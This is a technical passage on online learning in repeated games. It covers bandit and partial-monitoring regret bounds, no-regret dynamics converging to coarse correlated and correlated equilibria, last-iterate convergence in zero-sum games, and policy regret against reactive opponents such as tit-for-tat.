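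Most of the difference between 235 and 2,690 comes from the proofs, so it doesn't follow that seeing only one's own loss makes regret eleven times larger. The last step of the Exp3.P proof rounds several terms up, and keeping them separate gives about 2,130. The original bound of Auer and colleagues, for nearly the same strategy, gives about 4,460. A fairer comparison is between the two bounds for exponential weights before any allowance for luck, which are 83 with full information and 333 for pseudo-regret under bandit feedback.

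The figure of 27 is not a realistic target either. It concerns average regret, while the other two figures hold in 99 per cent of runs. It is also a weak bound for only four actions. If all four lose on independent tosses of a fair coin, every strategy loses 5,000 rounds on average, but the luckiest action loses only about 4,949. Every strategy therefore has an expected regret of about 51, even with full information. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's lower bound exceeds this simple one only when there are at least around 80 actions.

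So the table does not prove that bandit feedback is harder when $N=4$. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the formulas do prove it, since the lower bound under bandit feedback is 432 and exponential weights with full information has expected regret of at most 186.

The guarantee for Exp3.P also takes many rounds to become useful. In this example it allows regret equal to 27 per cent of the number of rounds. Bringing that down to 1 per cent takes about 7.2 million rounds, compared with about 55,000 for exponential weights with full information.

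### Without forced exploration, and without the logarithm

Exp3.P explores at a steady rate whatever it has learned. If one of the four actions never loses and the others always do, the player still expects about 490 losses in 10,000 rounds from exploration alone. Many researchers thought that high-probability bounds required this. Gergely Neu's *Explore no more* shows that they do not. The strategy there, Exp3-IX, is Exp3 without uniform play and with a small constant in the denominator of the estimate:

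$$\tilde\ell_{i,t}=\frac{\ell(i,J_t)}{p_{i,t}+\gamma}\quad\text{if }I_t=i,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise.}$$

The constant keeps every estimate below $1/\gamma$ and pulls the average estimate below the true loss, especially for rarely played actions. In the running example, $\gamma$ is about 0.004, so the average estimate is 96 per cent of the true loss for an action with probability 0.1, but only about 20 per cent for one with probability 0.001. Rarely played actions therefore look better than they are, and the player returns to them without being forced to. The bonus in Exp3.P creates the same optimism.

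The bound for Exp3-IX in the example is about 1,940, and the player does not need to choose $\delta$ in advance. If the player tunes the strategy to $\delta=0.01$, the same proof gives a bound of about 1,140. In another version, $\gamma$ and $\eta$ shrink over time, so the player does not need to know $n$ either. Its bound is about $\sqrt2$ times as large, and setting $\delta=1/n^2$ in this bound gives Hannan consistency without restarts.

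Removing the factor $\sqrt{\ln N}$ requires a different rule for turning estimated losses into probabilities. Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck found one in 2009. In the simplest case the player uses

$$p_{i,t}=\frac{1}{\eta^2(\tilde L_{i,t-1}-x_t)^2},$$

where $x_t$ lies below all the totals and makes the probabilities add up to 1. When an action is far behind, doubling the gap divides its probability by about four. Exponential weights would square the probability relative to the leader's, which makes it far smaller. *Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) derives the rule by replacing the Shannon entropy behind exponential weights with another measure of spread, the Tsallis entropy. The two terms of the Exp3 bound, which were proportional to $(\ln N)/\eta$ and $\eta nN$, become proportional to $\sqrt N/\eta$ and $\eta n\sqrt N$. Balancing them gives regret of at most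 $2\sqrt{2nN}$.

For four actions this bound is about 566, worse than the 333 for Exp3, and it is better only from 55 actions onwards. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) reduces the leading constant to less than 15 times that of the lower bound, which gives at most about 410 in the example. The same strategy has pseudo-regret of order $\ln n$ if the losses come from fixed distributions with a single best action, and the player need not know which kind of opponent they face.

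These logarithm-free bounds are on expected regret, and keeping expected regret this low makes large regret more likely. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove that if a strategy has expected regret of order $\sqrt{nN}$ against every fixed sequence, then for some sequence its regret reaches order $\sqrt{nN}\,\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability of about $\delta$. A strategy tuned to one value of $\delta$ can reduce the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$.

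Repeated games need a regret bound that holds with high probability against opponents who respond to the player's actions. The exact order of the best such bound was unknown until 2026. Against an oblivious adversary, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{nN\ln(1/\delta)}$. The bound for Exp3.P has $\ln(N/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$ because its proof adds up the probabilities of failure for all $N$ actions. In *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits*, Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni (2026) prove that, for small $\delta$ and large $n$, every strategy has some non-oblivious adversary who forces regret of order $\sqrt{nN\ln(N/\delta)}$ with probability at least $\delta$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's 2006 bound was therefore already optimal, apart from its constant.

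Recent work studies games in which the actions have a common structure. Bacchiocchi and colleagues consider a player who picks $m$ of $d$ items and sees only their total loss. Picking 5 items out of 50 allows more than two million actions, but the regret of their strategy is of order $\sqrt{dn\ln(K/\delta)}$, where $K$ is the number of actions, and the player has to store only $d$ numbers. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies games with linear payoffs and measures regret against the best payoff that a single action can guarantee. The terms in its regret bound that grow with $n$ likewise depend on the number of actions only through its logarithm.

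### Feedback poorer than one's own loss

Some players do not even learn their own loss. For example, a shopkeeper offers each customer a price from 1 to $N$ and sees only whether the customer buys. If the customer would have paid more, the shopkeeper loses the difference without finding out how large it was.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi treat this as a problem of partial monitoring. The player knows the loss matrix $L$ and a second matrix $H$, whose entry $h(i,j)$ is the signal that the player receives after taking action $i$ against move $j$. (A player in an unknown game knows neither.) The player can code the signals as numbers in any convenient way. Suppose that for some coding there are fixed weights $k(i,l)$ with

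$$\ell(i,j)=\sum_{l=1}^N k(i,l)\,h(l,j)\qquad\text{for all }i\text{ and }j.$$

In matrix form this is $L=KH$, where $K$ now denotes the matrix of weights. The player can then recover every loss from the signals that the actions would have produced. The estimate $k(i,I_t)\,h(I_t,J_t)/p_{I_t,t}$ is unbiased by the same argument as for importance weighting, and the player can use it in exponential weights. The bandit problem is the case where $H=L$ and $K$ is the identity matrix.

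The shopkeeper's problem meets the condition. We code a sale as 1 and a refusal as 0. A customer's highest acceptable price is $j$ exactly when they would buy at $j$ but not at $j+1$, so the signal at $j$ minus the signal at $j+1$ is 1 for that customer and 0 for customers with a different highest price. The loss at any price is a weighted sum of these differences.

The squared estimates in the Exp3 proof are now harder to control. The player may have to estimate the favourite action's performance using signals from another action, which is taken with a small probability $p$. The squared estimate is then of order $1/p^2$ in a proportion $p$ of rounds, so its average is of order $1/p$. The favourite's weight is close to 1, so multiplying by it does not offset this, and forced exploration guarantees only that $1/p$ is at most $N/\gamma$. The regret bound is therefore again of order $n^{2/3}$,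 and the average regret falls at rate $n^{-1/3}$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that this holds with high probability, even when opponents respond to the player's actions.

In some games this rate is the best possible. Suppose a worker sorts items of two types into two bins and never learns whether a choice was right. The worker can also break an item open, which reveals its type but always adds a loss of 1. After breaking $m$ items, the worker knows the share of each type to within about $1/\sqrt m$. If the types are almost equally common, the worker may still choose the wrong bin and lose about $n/\sqrt m$ over the whole game. The loss from breaking items grows in proportion to $m$, and the two losses balance when $m$ is of order $n^{2/3}$. For 10,000 items, that means breaking several hundred. In the bandit problem, by contrast, the player learns about a good action by taking it.

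With still poorer signals, Hannan consistency is impossible. In this example from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, the player's action has no effect on the signal:

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First action** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Second action** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Third action** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Signal** | a | b | b |

The opponent can toss a coin before play to decide whether to make move 2 in every round or move 3 in every round. The player sees only b's in both cases, so their actions don't depend on the coin. The second action loses in one case and the third in the other, while the first loses in both. The player's expected loss is therefore at least 1/2 per round, although one fixed action would have lost nothing, so the expected regret is at least $n/2$.

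Aldo Rustichini proposed a target that such a player can reach. It is the lowest expected loss that a mixed strategy can guarantee against every distribution of the opponents' moves that would produce the observed frequencies of signals. In the example, if the signal is a in a fraction $f$ of the rounds, the first action loses $1-f$ on average. An even mixture of the other two loses $(1+f)/2$, however the opponent divides the remaining rounds between moves 2 and 3. The target is the smaller of these two losses, which is 1/2 if the signal is always b.

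Rustichini proved that some strategy always reaches this target in the long run, but the proof does not construct one. Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz give explicit strategies in *Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring*. If the opponents' move alone determines the signal, as in the example, the average loss approaches the target at rate $n^{-1/2}$. If the signal also depends on the player's action, the rate is $n^{-1/3}$. When the signals are random, their strategies achieve slower rates of $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/5}$ in these two cases, up to logarithmic factors. They left open whether a player can do much better.

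## What happens when every player has no regret

If every player in a repeated game is Hannan consistent, each player's guarantee restricts what the others can do. In two-person zero-sum games, these restrictions are enough to bring the frequencies of play to equilibrium. In other games, they still allow some absurd outcomes, and ruling those out requires a stronger no-regret condition.

### Zero-sum games

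In a zero-sum game with value $V$, a Hannan-consistent player's average loss is at most $V$ in the long run. This loss is the opponent's gain, and a Hannan-consistent opponent gains at least $V$ on average in the long run. If both players are Hannan consistent, the average loss therefore converges to $V$.

The frequencies of play follow from adding the two regrets. Let $\hat p_n$ and $\hat q_n$ be the frequencies of the player's and the opponent's actions, and let $R_n$ and $R'_n$ be their external regrets. The average loss appears in both regrets with opposite signs and cancels:

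$$\max_j\ell(\hat p_n,j)-\min_i\ell(i,\hat q_n)=\frac{R_n+R'_n}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the duality gap of the two frequencies, which is zero only at an equilibrium. The gap cannot be negative, so it goes to zero, and the pair $(\hat p_n,\hat q_n)$ approaches the set of equilibria. In matching pennies, the gap is the distance between the player's frequency of heads and 1/2, plus the same distance for the opponent. If both use exponential weights with full information for 10,000 rounds, each has regret of at most 211 with probability 0.99. The two distances then sum to at most 0.042 with probability at least 0.98.

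This result concerns each player's frequencies separately. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi warn that the joint frequencies, which record how often each combination of actions occurs, need not approach an equilibrium. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both cycle through rock, paper and scissors in that order, so that every round is a draw. Each player uses each action a third of the time, as in equilibrium, and loses 1/2 per round. Any fixed action would have lost the same amount, so neither player has any regret. But in equilibrium the players would choose independently and draw only a third of the time. Either player here could also win every round by moving one step ahead in the cycle.

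### The Hannan set

Now let there be $K$ players with any interests. Write $a=(a_1,\dots,a_K)$ for a joint action, $\ell_k(a)$ for player $k$'s loss, and $(i,a_{-k})$ for the same joint action with player $k$'s part replaced by $i$. If $\hat P_n(a)$ is the fraction of rounds in which the players chose $a$, player $k$'s external regret per round is

$$\max_i\sum_a\hat P_n(a)\big(\ell_k(a)-\ell_k(i,a_{-k})\big).$$

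Hannan consistency makes the limit superior of this at most zero. The expression is continuous in $\hat P_n$, so every limit point $P$ of the joint frequencies satisfies

$$\sum_aP(a)\,\ell_k(a)\;\le\;\sum_aP(a)\,\ell_k(i,a_{-k})\qquad\text{for every player }k\text{ and action }i.$$

The distributions that satisfy these inequalities form the Hannan set, and economists call them coarse correlated equilibria. Since the joint distributions form a closed and bounded set, the distance from $\hat P_n$ to the Hannan set goes to zero with probability 1. The frequencies may still never converge to a single distribution.

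The set can contain very foolish play. Suppose two friends want to meet every day at one of two cafés, North and South. Each loses 0.6 if they miss each other. Each can also pay a pointless entrance fee of 0.3. One friend's losses are:

| | Other friend at North | Other friend at South |
|---|---|---|
| **North, free** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **North, with fee** | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **South, free** | 0.6 | 0 |
| **South, with fee** | 0.9 | 0.3 |

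Paying is strictly dominated, because going to the same café without paying is better whatever the other friend does. But suppose the friends alternate between the cafés together and both pay every day. Each loses 0.3 per day. A friend who had always gone to North without paying would have missed the other half the time, and so would also have lost 0.3 per day on average. The same is true of South. Each friend's average external regret is therefore zero, and the joint distribution lies in the Hannan set, although both take a dominated action every day.

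The two friends can end up like this and still be Hannan consistent if each keeps to the pattern until the other departs from it, then switches permanently to regret matching. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) proves that in some games the Hannan set contains distributions that put weight only on strictly dominated actions, and concludes that convergence to the set often reveals very little about what the players will do.

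In some games, vanishing external regret still limits the total loss. One class is congestion games, where the loss from using a resource, such as a road, depends on how many players use it. According to Xu and Zhao, the worst-case guarantee on total welfare at Nash equilibria also holds in the long run for players with no regret, even if their play never converges. Blum and Mansour describe a stronger result for traffic with very many drivers, each with a negligible effect on the others. If every driver keeps external regret low, the traffic flow approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

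### Internal regret and correlated equilibrium

The friends' mistake becomes visible if we compare actions in pairs. For two actions $i$ and $k$ of one player, let

$$R_n(i\to k)=\sum_{t\le n:\,I_t=i}\big(\ell(i,J_t)-\ell(k,J_t)\big).$$

This is what the player would have saved by taking $k$ in every round where they took $i$ and changing nothing else. Internal regret is the largest of these numbers. A friend who replaced "North, with fee" by "North, free" would have saved 0.3 on half of the days, so the internal regret is 0.15 per day. The players who always draw have internal regret of 1/6 per round, because playing paper whenever they played rock would have turned a third of the rounds from draws into wins.

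External regret for action $k$ is the sum of $R_n(i\to k)$ over all $i$. It is therefore at most $N-1$ times the internal regret, so a player whose internal regret per round vanishes is also Hannan consistent.

The corresponding equilibrium concept comes from Robert Aumann, who introduced it in 1974. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution $P$ that all the players know, and privately tells each player only their own part. $P$ is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying an instruction while the others obey theirs:

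$$\sum_{a:\,a_k=i}P(a)\big(\ell_k(a)-\ell_k(i',a_{-k})\big)\le0\qquad\text{for every player }k\text{ and actions }i,i'.$$

If a mediator tosses a coin and sends both friends to the same café without charging a fee, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Under the Hannan set's condition, a player can deviate only by committing to one action before hearing any instruction. This doesn't help the friends who pay the fee, because they would lose their coordination. Under the condition for a correlated equilibrium, a player can also deviate after hearing the instruction, so a friend told to go to North and pay could go to North without paying.

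For the joint frequencies $\hat P_n$, the left-hand side of the definition equals player $k$'s $R_n(i\to i')/n$. By the same continuity argument as for the Hannan set, joint play therefore approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1 if every player's internal regret per round vanishes. Hart and Mas-Colell prove the converse in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*.

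Vanishing internal regret also removes the problem with joint play in rock-paper-scissors. In a correlated equilibrium, each action the player is instructed to take is a best reply to the distribution of the opponent's actions given that instruction, so the player's expected loss after any instruction is at most $V$. In a zero-sum game these losses average to exactly $V$, so each must equal $V$, which requires the opponent's distribution to be an equilibrium strategy after every instruction. Rock-paper-scissors has only one such strategy, so the opponent plays each action a third of the time whatever the player does, and the joint frequencies approach 1/9 for each outcome.

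A computer can find approximate correlated equilibria by simulating players with low internal regret. By Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound, two players with ten actions each need about 49,000 rounds to reach, with probability 0.99, a joint distribution in which neither player can reduce their average loss per round by more than 0.05 by replacing one action with another.

### Conditional regret matching

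Hart and Mas-Colell published a simple rule of this kind in 2000. It compares each action only with the one the player took last, whereas unconditional regret matching compares each action with everything the player has done. The player needs to know their own loss matrix and see the others' moves. After round $n$, the player does the following:

1. For every pair of actions, calculate the average regret $D_n(i,k)=R_n(i\to k)/n$.
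2. Let $i$ be the action just played. For each other action $k$, switch to $k$ with probability $D_n(i,k)_+/\mu$, where $\mu$ is a constant.
3. With the remaining probability, play $i$ again.

With losses between 0 and 1, any $\mu$ above $N-1$ leaves a positive probability of repeating the last action. A larger $\mu$ makes the player switch less often.

After 30 rounds, the two players who always draw have each played every action ten times. Their external regrets are all zero, so unconditional regret matching gives them no reason to change. But $D_{30}(\text{rock},\text{paper})=10\times0.5/30=1/6$, so if they have just played rock and $\mu=3$, each switches to paper with probability 1/18 and otherwise plays rock again. Neither switches to scissors, because it would have lost to rock.

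Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player follows this rule, the joint frequencies converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. The players do not need to know one another's losses.

The rule must give each player some chance of repeating their last action. Suppose instead that the friends start at different cafés and switch whenever the other café looks better. Each day both regret not having gone to the other café, so both switch and miss each other again. No distribution concentrated on these missed meetings is a correlated equilibrium. Under the actual rule, one friend eventually stays while the other switches, and they meet.

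The theorem assumes that all players use the rule. An opponent who knows that a player uses it can keep that player's internal regret positive, although Hart and Mas-Colell say the rule works against a wide class of less sophisticated behaviour. For protection against every opponent, they give a second procedure. The player draws an action from a mixed strategy $p$ that satisfies

$$\sum_kp_k\,D_n(k,i)_+=p_i\sum_kD_n(i,k)_+\qquad\text{for every action }i.$$

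If the regrets stayed fixed and the player kept switching by the simple rule, $p$ would give possible long-run frequencies of the actions, with as many switches into each action as out of it. This balance gives Blackwell's condition. Against any move $j$, the expected change in the regrets, weighted by the current positive regrets, is

$$\sum_{i,k}D_n(i,k)_+\,p_i\big(\ell(i,j)-\ell(k,j)\big)=\sum_i\ell(i,j)\Big(p_i\sum_kD_n(i,k)_+-\sum_kp_k\,D_n(k,i)_+\Big)=0 .$$

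The player's internal regret per round therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ whatever the others do. In the example of repeated draws, $p$ gives each action probability 1/3. To get this guarantee, the player has to solve a system of $N$ linear equations every round.

### Modified regret matching for unknown games

In an unknown game, a player cannot calculate $D_n(i,k)$, because they never learn what $k$ would have brought in the rounds where they played $i$. Hart and Mas-Colell estimate it from the rounds where the player did play $k$. If $\ell_t$ is the loss received in round $t$ and $p_{i,t}$ the probability of taking action $i$, the substitute is

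$$C_n(i,k)=\frac1n\Big(\sum_{t\le n:\,I_t=i}\ell_t-\sum_{t\le n:\,I_t=k}\frac{p_{i,t}}{p_{k,t}}\,\ell_t\Big).$$

Suppose that in some round the player had probability 0.6 of taking $i$ and 0.2 of taking $k$, and they took $k$ and lost 0.5. This round adds $3\times0.5=1.5$ to the second sum, because the player was three times as likely to take $i$ as $k$. Dividing by $p_{k,t}$ makes the estimate right on average, as with importance weighting. Round $t$ adds $p_{i,t}\,\ell(k,J_t)$ to the second sum in expectation, the probability of taking $i$ times the loss that $k$ would have brought.

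The estimate breaks down if the player stops taking $k$, so the procedure includes small random trembles. Let $i$ be the last action. The player switches to each other action $k$ with probability

$$(1-\delta_n)\min\Big\{\frac{C_n(i,k)_+}{\mu},\,\frac1{N-1}\Big\}+\frac{\delta_n}{N},$$

and otherwise repeats $i$. The upper limit of $1/(N-1)$ is there because estimated regrets can be much larger than real ones, and the switching probabilities might otherwise add up to more than 1. The probability of a tremble, $\delta_n$, falls like $n^{-\gamma}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/4. If it fell too quickly, the ratios in $C_n$ could become too large for their errors to average out, and if it did not fall at all, the players would reach only approximate correlated equilibria.

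Hart and Mas-Colell prove that if every player uses modified regret matching, then with probability 1 every limit point of the joint frequencies of play is a correlated equilibrium. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that there are bandit strategies whose internal regret per round goes to zero against any opponents, and that joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if every player uses one of these strategies, even if the players choose different ones.

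### Why neither procedure guarantees a Nash equilibrium

Players choose independently in a Nash equilibrium, but vanishing regret does not require independence. If the friends alternate between the cafés together without paying, neither has any internal regret, and their joint frequencies are half North–North and half South–South. If they chose independently with the same individual frequencies, they would miss each other half the time. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the shared history of play can coordinate the players as a mediator would, so there is no reason to expect independence in the long run.

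The correlated equilibria form a convex set because they are defined by a finite list of linear inequalities, and Blackwell's method is well suited to convex sets. Nash equilibria are defined by a more complicated fixed-point condition and may lie in separate pieces. The friends' game has three Nash equilibria: both go to the first café, both go to the second, or each tosses a coin. Mixtures of these joint distributions are generally not Nash equilibria.

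Under conditional regret matching, the joint frequencies sometimes converge to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. If they don't, they must leave the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often. While they are inside the set, no regret is positive, so no player switches actions. If they stayed inside for good, the players would repeat the same joint action forever.

Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that the difficulty extends beyond regret-based procedures. In their 2003 paper *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, they proved that no continuous adjustment process leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game if each player's behaviour is independent of the others' payoffs.

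### Faster learning from bandit feedback

In zero-sum games, two bandit players with regret of order $\sqrt{nN}$ bring the duality gap of their average play down to order $\sqrt{N/n}$. No pair of strategies improves on this order in $n$ for every game, but Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, show that two players who both use Tsallis-INF do better in many games. Each has pseudo-regret of at most order

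$$c_1\ln n+\sqrt{c_2n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the game, and $c_2$ is small if the equilibrium is close to a single pair of actions.

If the only equilibrium is a pair of fixed actions, $c_2$ is zero and only the logarithmic term remains. Once the opponent nearly always takes their equilibrium action, the player faces almost the same problem as a gambler whose machines have fixed distributions. $c_1$ depends on how much worse the other actions are. If one of them loses only 0.01 more than the best action, it contributes about 100 to $c_1$. Ito and colleagues prove that no reasonable strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if a single program controls both players. Against an arbitrary opponent, each player still has the usual guarantee of order $\sqrt{nN}$.

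Their bounds are on pseudo-regret, so they control the duality gap of the players' average strategies only after those strategies are also averaged over all possible runs. The gap in a single run can be much larger, as the coin-tosser example showed.

*Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) gets a similar logarithmic bound by eliminating pairs of actions that are unlikely to be the equilibrium.

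### Does actual play settle down?

Players' day-to-day mixed strategies may behave quite differently from their averages. Xu and Zhao report that when both players of a zero-sum game use exponential weights, their strategies move away from any equilibrium that gives every action positive probability, even with full information.

Ito and colleagues show that with Tsallis-INF, actual play converges if the only equilibrium is a pair of fixed actions. The expected duality gap in round $n$ is then of order $(\ln n)/\sqrt n$, although the constant depends on the game and can be large.

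For zero-sum games in general, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that bandit players who do not see each other's actions have to accept slower convergence if they want actual play to settle down. They use a game in which the player loses 1 with these probabilities:

| | Opponent's first action | Opponent's second action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player's first action** | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
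| **Player's second action** | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The player does not know whether $\varepsilon$ is, say, 0.05 or −0.05. In equilibrium they should take the first action with probability 0.59 in one case and 0.43 in the other. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is a fair coin toss in both cases, and against it each of the player's actions loses exactly half the time whatever $\varepsilon$ is. An opponent who plays perfectly therefore prevents the player from learning anything about $\varepsilon$.

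If the opponent's probabilities differ from 1/2 by $d$, the loss rates of the player's first action in the two cases differ by $4d\varepsilon$ (taking $\varepsilon$ as positive). Detecting this difference takes about $1/(d\varepsilon)^2$ rounds, up to constants. When only the averages have to converge, the opponent can keep $d$ large while the player learns, and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. If actual play must stay within about $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, $d$ can be no larger than about $\varepsilon$, so the player needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds. The gap then shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$ after $n$ rounds.

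If the guarantee is on the expected gap, the opponent can also play very differently from equilibrium in a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the rounds, and the player learns from those rounds. This takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ rounds.

| What has to converge | Order of the gap after $n$ rounds | Increase in rounds needed for a gap ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Average play | $n^{-1/2}$ | 100 times |
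| Actual play, in expectation | $n^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Actual play, with high probability | $n^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times |

Fiegel and colleagues gave strategies that match these limits up to logarithmic factors. One requires the players to share a random number before play so that they explore in the same rounds. Another needs no shared number, but the players must know the length of the game, and the guarantee holds only near its end. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) removed the need for a shared number and a known game length in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. Each player adds a penalty that grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero, and gradually weakens this penalty. With high probability, the gap is of order $n^{-1/4}$ in every round, up to logarithmic factors.

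The rate is slow because the players don't see each other's actions. In the example, a player who also sees the opponent's action can estimate each entry of the table separately and so learn $\varepsilon$ even against a fair coin. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this information restores the rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for actual play. The players must still explore carefully, because testing whether a pair of actions is an equilibrium means trying deviations from it, and the resulting pairs may be far from equilibrium. The players estimate the matrix and calculate new strategies only about $\log n$ times, again with a penalty on small probabilities.

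With $N$ actions per player, their bound on the gap is of order $N^2/\sqrt n$. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces this to $\sqrt{N/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, with a strategy that stores only a few lists of $N$ numbers. With ten actions, the same accuracy takes a thousandth as many rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The dependence on both $N$ and $n$ is the best possible, because when the opponent's action does not affect the losses, the game is an ordinary bandit problem and seeing that action does not help.

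## Opponents who react: what external regret leaves out

External regret compares the player's payoff with what the best fixed action would have earned against the same opponents' moves. Opponents who react to the player would have moved differently if the player had, so the comparison may describe a sequence of play that could never have happened. In some games, this makes low regret a poor goal.

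### The prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The example is easier to follow in payoffs than in losses. (Subtracting a payoff from 5 and dividing by 5 gives a loss between 0 and 1.) The player's payoffs are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

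Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the player's previous action. A player who always cooperates earns 3 per round. Defecting against the same moves would have earned 5, so each round adds 2 to the player's regret for not defecting. Cooperating when the opponent defects adds 1. Defecting leaves this regret unchanged, so it never falls.

A Hannan-consistent player can therefore cooperate in only a vanishing share of the rounds. The opponent copies the player's moves, so the player earns about 1 per round in the long run, a third of what it would have earned by always cooperating.

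De Farias and Megiddo use this example in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* to argue against minimizing regret in repeated games. Stronger regret conditions of the same kind have the same problem. Internal regret also rises by 1 or 2 with each cooperation, because defecting instead would have earned that much more. So does swap regret, which considers replacing several actions at once and vanishes exactly when internal regret does. In simulations from *Hierarchies of No-regret Algorithms* (2026), players with no swap regret and players using exponential weights both learned to defect.

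### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that takes reactions into account. Against an opponent who moves according to $J_t=g_t(I_1,\dots,I_{t-1})$, the player's policy regret is

$$P_n=\mathbb E\sum_{t=1}^n\ell(I_t,J_t)-\min_i\sum_{t=1}^n\ell\big(i,\,g_t(i,\dots,i)\big).$$

The second sum is what the player would really have lost by taking action $i$ from the first round onwards. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret is the same as expected external regret. Over 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, the two measures rank the player's options in opposite orders (both regrets are in payoff units):

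| Player | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether having no policy regret implies having no external regret. The first row of the table shows that in general it does not.

Arora and colleagues also point out that a player can lower external regret by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose that whenever the player takes one particular action, every action loses 1 in the next round. A player who keeps taking it loses 1 in every round after the first but has almost no external regret, because no other action would have done better in those rounds.

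But a Hannan-consistent player sometimes loses much less than they would have by repeating any single action. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi describe a game with two actions that both lose 1 in every round of the first half. In the second half, the action that the player had used less often never loses, and the other always loses 1. A player who sticks to one action loses 1 in all $n$ rounds. A Hannan-consistent player learns to use the action that no longer loses, and so loses only about $n/2$ in total. Their policy regret is therefore about $-n/2$.

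### Punishing the first move forever

Arora and colleagues prove with a short construction that no strategy can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Let $y$ be the action that the player is most likely to take in round 1, and let $p$ be its probability, which is at least $1/N$. Every action has loss 0 in round 1. If the player takes $y$ in that round, every action has loss 1 in all later rounds; otherwise, all losses stay at 0.

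The player's expected loss is $p(n-1)$, while a player who always took some other action would lose nothing. Policy regret is therefore at least $(n-1)/N$. The player cannot learn to avoid $y$, because the damage is permanent by the time they discover it. External regret is zero in every run, since all actions have the same loss in each round.

De Farias and Megiddo give a similar example in matching pennies. The opponent tosses a fair coin for the first $s$ rounds. If the player's choices in those rounds match a secret string of heads and tails, the opponent names the same side for the rest of the game. Otherwise, the opponent keeps tossing the coin. Someone who knew the string could win every later round. A player who does not know it has one chance to guess it. If $s=10$ and the opponent picks the string at random, the guess succeeds with probability at most 1/1,024.

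### Holding each action for a block of rounds

The player can achieve low policy regret only if the opponent eventually forgets the player's past actions. Arora and colleagues assume that the loss in each round depends only on the player's current action and the $m$ actions before it. Tit-for-tat satisfies this assumption with $m=1$, as does a fixed penalty for switching actions.

The player then holds each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds and compares the average losses of whole blocks. A block of three rounds is enough to change the comparison in the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the total payoff from a block of cooperation or defection against tit-for-tat, depending on what the player did in the round before the block.

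| Block length | After cooperating: cooperate / defect | After defecting: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 6 / 6 | 3 / 2 |
| 3 | 9 / 7 | 6 / 3 |
| 10 | 30 / 14 | 27 / 10 |

In a single round, defecting always pays more. Over three rounds, the opponent has time to respond, and cooperating pays more whatever came before.

Arora and colleagues turn this into a general conversion. Take any bandit strategy whose pseudo-regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$ against opponents who respond. Let it choose one action per block, and tell it only the block's average loss. If $\tau>m$, the policy regret is at most

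$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac n\tau\right)+\frac{nm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

The first term arises because the strategy makes only $n/\tau$ decisions, each of which affects $\tau$ rounds. The second accounts for the first $m$ rounds of every block, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block. The last term covers an incomplete block at the end. A bound on pseudo-regret is enough because the loss from always taking action $i$ does not depend on the player's draws.

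For Exp3, Arora and colleagues use $R(J)=\sqrt{7JN\ln N}$. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second, and the bound is smallest when $\tau$ is of order $n^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $n^{2/3}$. With two actions, $m=1$ and 10,000 rounds, blocks of ten rounds give a bound of about 1,995. Against tit-for-tat, this guarantees an expected payoff of about 2 per round. Over a million rounds, blocks of 47 guarantee about 2.79 per round, close to the 3 that steady cooperation earns.

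The player does not need to know $m$. A player who does can leave the first $m$ rounds of each block out of the average, so that the strategy only needs a guarantee against oblivious adversaries. They can also choose the block length based on $m$, which makes the main term of the bound grow like $m^{1/3}$ instead of $m+1$.

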